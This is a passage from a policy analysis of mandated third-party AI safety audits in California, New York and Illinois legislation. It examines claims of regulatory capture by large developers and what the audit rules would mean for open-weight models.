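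The opposition in 2024 is therefore evidence against the idea that large companies were using SB 1047 to shut out competitors. It is weaker evidence about their views on audits, because the bill also contained shutdown requirements, large fines and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. A company could have objected to all of those and still been willing to accept an audit.

In Illinois, however, two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, openly endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Legislators amended the draft partly to address Anthropic's concerns.

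Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford audits and supported a law requiring them, which looks more like what Andreessen predicted. But the law exempts companies below a revenue threshold, so it gives the two companies little protection against startups. The other companies it covers include some of the richest in the world, which can afford audits at least as easily. A company that has just crossed the threshold is most at risk, but if an audit costs around $1 million, the disadvantage is small.

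Anthropic and OpenAI may have had other commercial reasons. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the California committee's September analysis, Anthropic argued that without legal requirements, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. It said the bill would create "a level playing field". If a company already spends money on safety, it benefits when its rivals have to do so too. This motive is self-interested, but the law could still make AI safer, and the benefit doesn't depend on excluding small companies.

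Large companies also had ties to opponents of SB 315, since Google and Meta belong to NetChoice. Their membership doesn't show what either company thought of the bill, but it makes it harder to describe the fight as big companies that wanted audits against small ones that didn't.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

Regulatory capture can also work the other way, with companies persuading legislators to remove a rule that would have applied to them. California's SB 53 is the best-documented example. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require yearly third-party audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, and the committee explained in its July analysis that the delay would give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The same amendments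 exempted companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue, to avoid burdening smaller startups.

By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this first among the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". All the registered opponents it named, including those who would have accepted an amended bill, were business or trade associations. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

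The higher threshold had already exempted most of the companies for which an audit might have been a heavy expense, so concern for startups cannot easily explain why the audits were removed too. The 2030 start date had also given auditors more than four years to prepare. The analysis does not identify which group asked for the removal or give its reasons, and legislators may have had their own doubts about audits. Still, the committee's account is more direct evidence of industry influence than anything McCune offered for his claim about advocacy groups.

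New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement too. The American Innovators Network planned to spend at least $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and other work against the act and similar bills. The network argued that the bills would consolidate power for "big tech", Route Fifty reported. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* welcomed her amendments for recognising "the unique needs of Little Tech" but did not mention audits.

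It is less clear when New York removed the audits, and at whose request. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights dated the removal to the negotiations after the legislature's vote. But *LawAI research notes II*, a memo comparing audit rules in several places, describes version A-6453-B of the act, like California's bill, as relying on transparency instead of audits. The legislature passed that version in June 2025, so legislators may have dropped the audits before the final vote rather than in the later negotiations with Hochul.

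Whoever asked for the change, it most directly benefited the large developers that the act would have required to hire auditors. A campaign on behalf of small companies may have helped some of their largest competitors avoid an audit.

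## Would mandated audits harm open-source models?

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can still watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model after release. A company that publishes the model's weights gives up that control, because anyone who downloads a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on. Users can also remove safeguards, since fine-tuning can easily undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted in July 2024.

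The developer of an open-weight model can't promise much about what the model will do once other people have it, so a law that demands such promises is harder on that developer than on a company selling access to a closed model. Startups are affected too, because many build on free models instead of training their own. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents of SB 1047 said their ultimate fear was that companies like Meta would stop releasing free models.

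### LeCun, Meta and the AI Alliance

Yann LeCun held his position before the bill existed. In an AFP interview in The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021), he said he generally favoured regulating "a particular application rather than a technology". On this view, the state might regulate a medical product that uses AI, but should not regulate the underlying model or the research behind it.

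In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. LeCun replied on X that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, he blamed their inexperience and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead", and he has consistently argued that fears of catastrophe are premature and could harm open research. If those fears led the state to restrict developers that give models away, they could also help competitors that sell closed models.

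LeCun didn't mention audits in either statement. His principle counts somewhat against them, since auditing a model developer regulates the technology. But an auditor who checks a company's records does not stop its researchers from publishing. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start his own company.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Andrew Ng argued that developers could not ensure that nobody would ever use their models to cause $500 million in damage. He said a law holding them liable for such misuse would stifle open-source developers in particular.

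In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The passages in Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* show that this second objection was about safety evaluations, though it resembles the later argument against audits. Sherman said there were no benchmarks for the testing the bill required developers to do themselves.

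The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other organisations, called for a veto after the bill passed. It said the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and "increase reliance on proprietary systems". The group didn't mention audits, and said it was repeating concerns from May 2024, a month before the bill included an audit mandate.

In the last part of its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 favoured closed models. Wiener had presented a planned advisory committee on open source as support. The firm replied that the committee could only add to developers' burdens, because the bill already set minimum duties for everyone and courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable. This part of the letter doesn't mention audits either.

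### The provisions behind the worry

Trade groups were already warning about harm to open-source models before the audit mandate. In a May 2024 coalition letter, the Software & Information Industry Association and its allies blamed two provisions, one requiring developers to be able to shut their models down and one that might make them liable for later uses "over which they have no control" (SIIA, 2024).

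A model's developer could not have met the shutdown duty if it had covered downloaded copies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that developers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might switch off, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Wiener answered in July that the duty covered only models in the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, saying the text set this limit for derivatives but not for covered models themselves.

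In August, the California Legislature settled whether developers had to shut down copies of their models running on other people's computers. The enrolled bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer", so developers had no duty to shut down those copies.

The rules for derivatives were harder to fix. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a covered model, to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm. This duty extended to derivatives outside the developer's control, which for an open-weight model could include versions made by people the developer had never heard of. The bill also banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm.

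The August amendments softened these rules. Earlier drafts required a safety framework that would provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, while the final bill required "reasonable care". Legislators also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Someone who spent more than that and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would become the developer of a new covered model. Wiener said in MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) that the original developer would not be responsible once someone had effectively turned its model into a different one.

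That protection would rarely have helped in the most worrying case, the removal of a model's safeguards. This takes far less computing than the threshold, so the person who did it would not have become a developer under the bill. Oddly, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, leaves out most cheap modifications. But the original developer still had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later changes, and the bill's definition of such changes included removing safeguards.

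In an updated letter that CCIA (2024) posted in late August, a trade coalition said the amendments had not solved the problem and that liability would still prevent companies from open-sourcing large models. This concern was reasonable, because a company's lawyers might well have advised against releasing a model's weights if they couldn't predict how a court would judge someone else's modifications.

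Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop some releases and thought it should. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, he wrote that a developer would be fined only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused or materially enabled a critical harm. The enrolled bill also allowed fines for an imminent threat to public safety, so developers were slightly less protected than he suggested.

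Whether these rules were wise depends on how dangerous one expects the models to be. But if legislators had deleted only the audit clause, an open-weight developer would still have faced the same duties over derivative models and the same possible fines.

### Who would have been audited?

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then the most powerful open-weight model. Meta said it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the model. That is 38 percent of SB 1047's 10^26 threshold for newly trained models, so Llama 3.1 would not have been a covered model and Meta would not have needed an audit for it.

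A startup that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 wouldn't have needed an audit either. The lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Llama 3.1 was one of the three models that Andreessen Horowitz had wrongly measured against that threshold. No models were covered under the correct threshold, so no startup could have become a developer by fine-tuning one.

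Meta's next model might have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. At the growth rate the firm cited, 4.1-fold a year, the computing power used to train Meta's largest model would have passed that level in about eight months.

Suppose Meta had then spent $200 million training a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations and published its weights. Meta would have needed a yearly audit. A startup that fine-tuned the model with 10^24 operations, for about $1 million at the same price per operation, would not have needed one. A company that fine-tuned it with 4 × 10^25 operations, for about $40 million, would have created a new covered model and had to hire its own auditor.

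Under the enrolled bill, people who modified a covered model had duties only if they crossed the fine-tuning thresholds. The bill's definition of a derivative extended the original developer's duties to modified versions. This contradicts Andreessen Horowitz's earlier warning that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

### What would an audit add?

SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess the steps a developer had taken to comply, not to certify that a model's safeguards would stay in place. No auditor could honestly certify that for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards, but an auditor could still check some of the developer's steps.

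For example, a developer could fine-tune its model to remove the refusals and then test how much the unprotected version helps with designing a biological weapon. An auditor could check the records of this test as with any other. The bill would have made this easier, because safety frameworks had to state their requirements clearly enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them.

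Audits pose a problem for open models if the unprotected version does help. An auditor could give a closed model's developer credit for safeguards that users can't easily remove, but for an open model would have to consider whether releasing it at all was an unreasonable risk. The auditor would then put the answer in a public report that the Attorney General could use in court. An audit could therefore have discouraged open releases indirectly, by making the ban on unreasonable risk easier to enforce. This is the best argument that the audit clause itself threatened open source, although it depends on the ban.

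The yearly audit would not have delayed a release, because developers could publish a model without waiting for the auditor's report. The June 2024 draft required certificates, so a slow auditor could have delayed any covered model, open or closed, for months.

Audits after release are less useful for open-weight models because developers can't recall copies of the weights. If a company publishes a model's weights just after one audit, the next auditor might not discover for a year that the company skipped a safety test. The company could still run the test, but it couldn't take the model offline as it could with a closed one. An audit before release would therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones, but it would also slow them down more.

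Andreessen Horowitz wrote that one advantage of open models is that governments, regulators and the public can evaluate them more transparently. Other opponents wrote in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which makes independent safety evaluations much easier.

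A compliance audit can check things that outsiders can't learn from a model's weights, such as whether the developer protected the weights from theft before release, ran the tests it had promised, or gave its safety staff any authority. Outsiders also usually can't examine an open model until it is too late to withdraw it.

### Open-weight developers in Illinois

The Illinois law has no exemption for open-weight models, but it leaves out the provisions that caused most of the alarm in California. As enacted by the General Assembly, it contains no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing risky models and no separate rules for derivative models. It counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must also publish a transparency report. Its cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased model weights",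 so developers don't have to secure weights they have already published.

A large developer of open-weight models will still need a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor will check whether it followed its own safety framework, including any promise to test models with their safeguards removed. Because the law doesn't ban unreasonable risk, the auditor won't have to decide whether the company should have released the weights. One small uncertainty is how long the company must keep each audit report. The requirement lasts for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years, and it isn't clear when the deployment of a freely copied model ends.

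Most of the law's opponents did not raise open source in 2026. Amy Bos (2026) did not mention it in testimony for NetChoice or in a veto request, although Meta is a NetChoice member. CCIA also left it out of its veto request, though it had posted the coalition's warning about open-sourcing two years earlier. The Consumer Technology Association came closer, complaining that the bill did not clearly address liability "when downstream users modify AI models". The audit is the part of SB 1047 that Illinois kept, so the trade groups' silence suggests that their fears in 2024 were mainly about liability and shutdowns.

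Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network was an exception. He told The Center Square that the work of adapting open-source models for the legal or medical industry was "going to potentially go away". He also argued that smaller companies building on such models could fall under the law's definition of a frontier developer (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

Kudon's reading is plausible. The Act counts "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning toward a model's computing power. If a startup fine-tuned an open model that someone else had trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the resulting model would be above the threshold however little computing the startup used. But the Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model "using computing power" above the threshold, which could mean that only the startup's own computing counts.

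Even on Kudon's reading, a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would not need an audit. It would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the Act's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers. Large companies outside the AI industry have more reason to worry. A hospital group or bank with over $500 million in revenue that fine-tuned an open model for its own use could have to hire a frontier AI auditor, even if it had never trained a model from scratch. Legislators could prevent this by stating that a company's total includes only the computing it has done or paid for itself.
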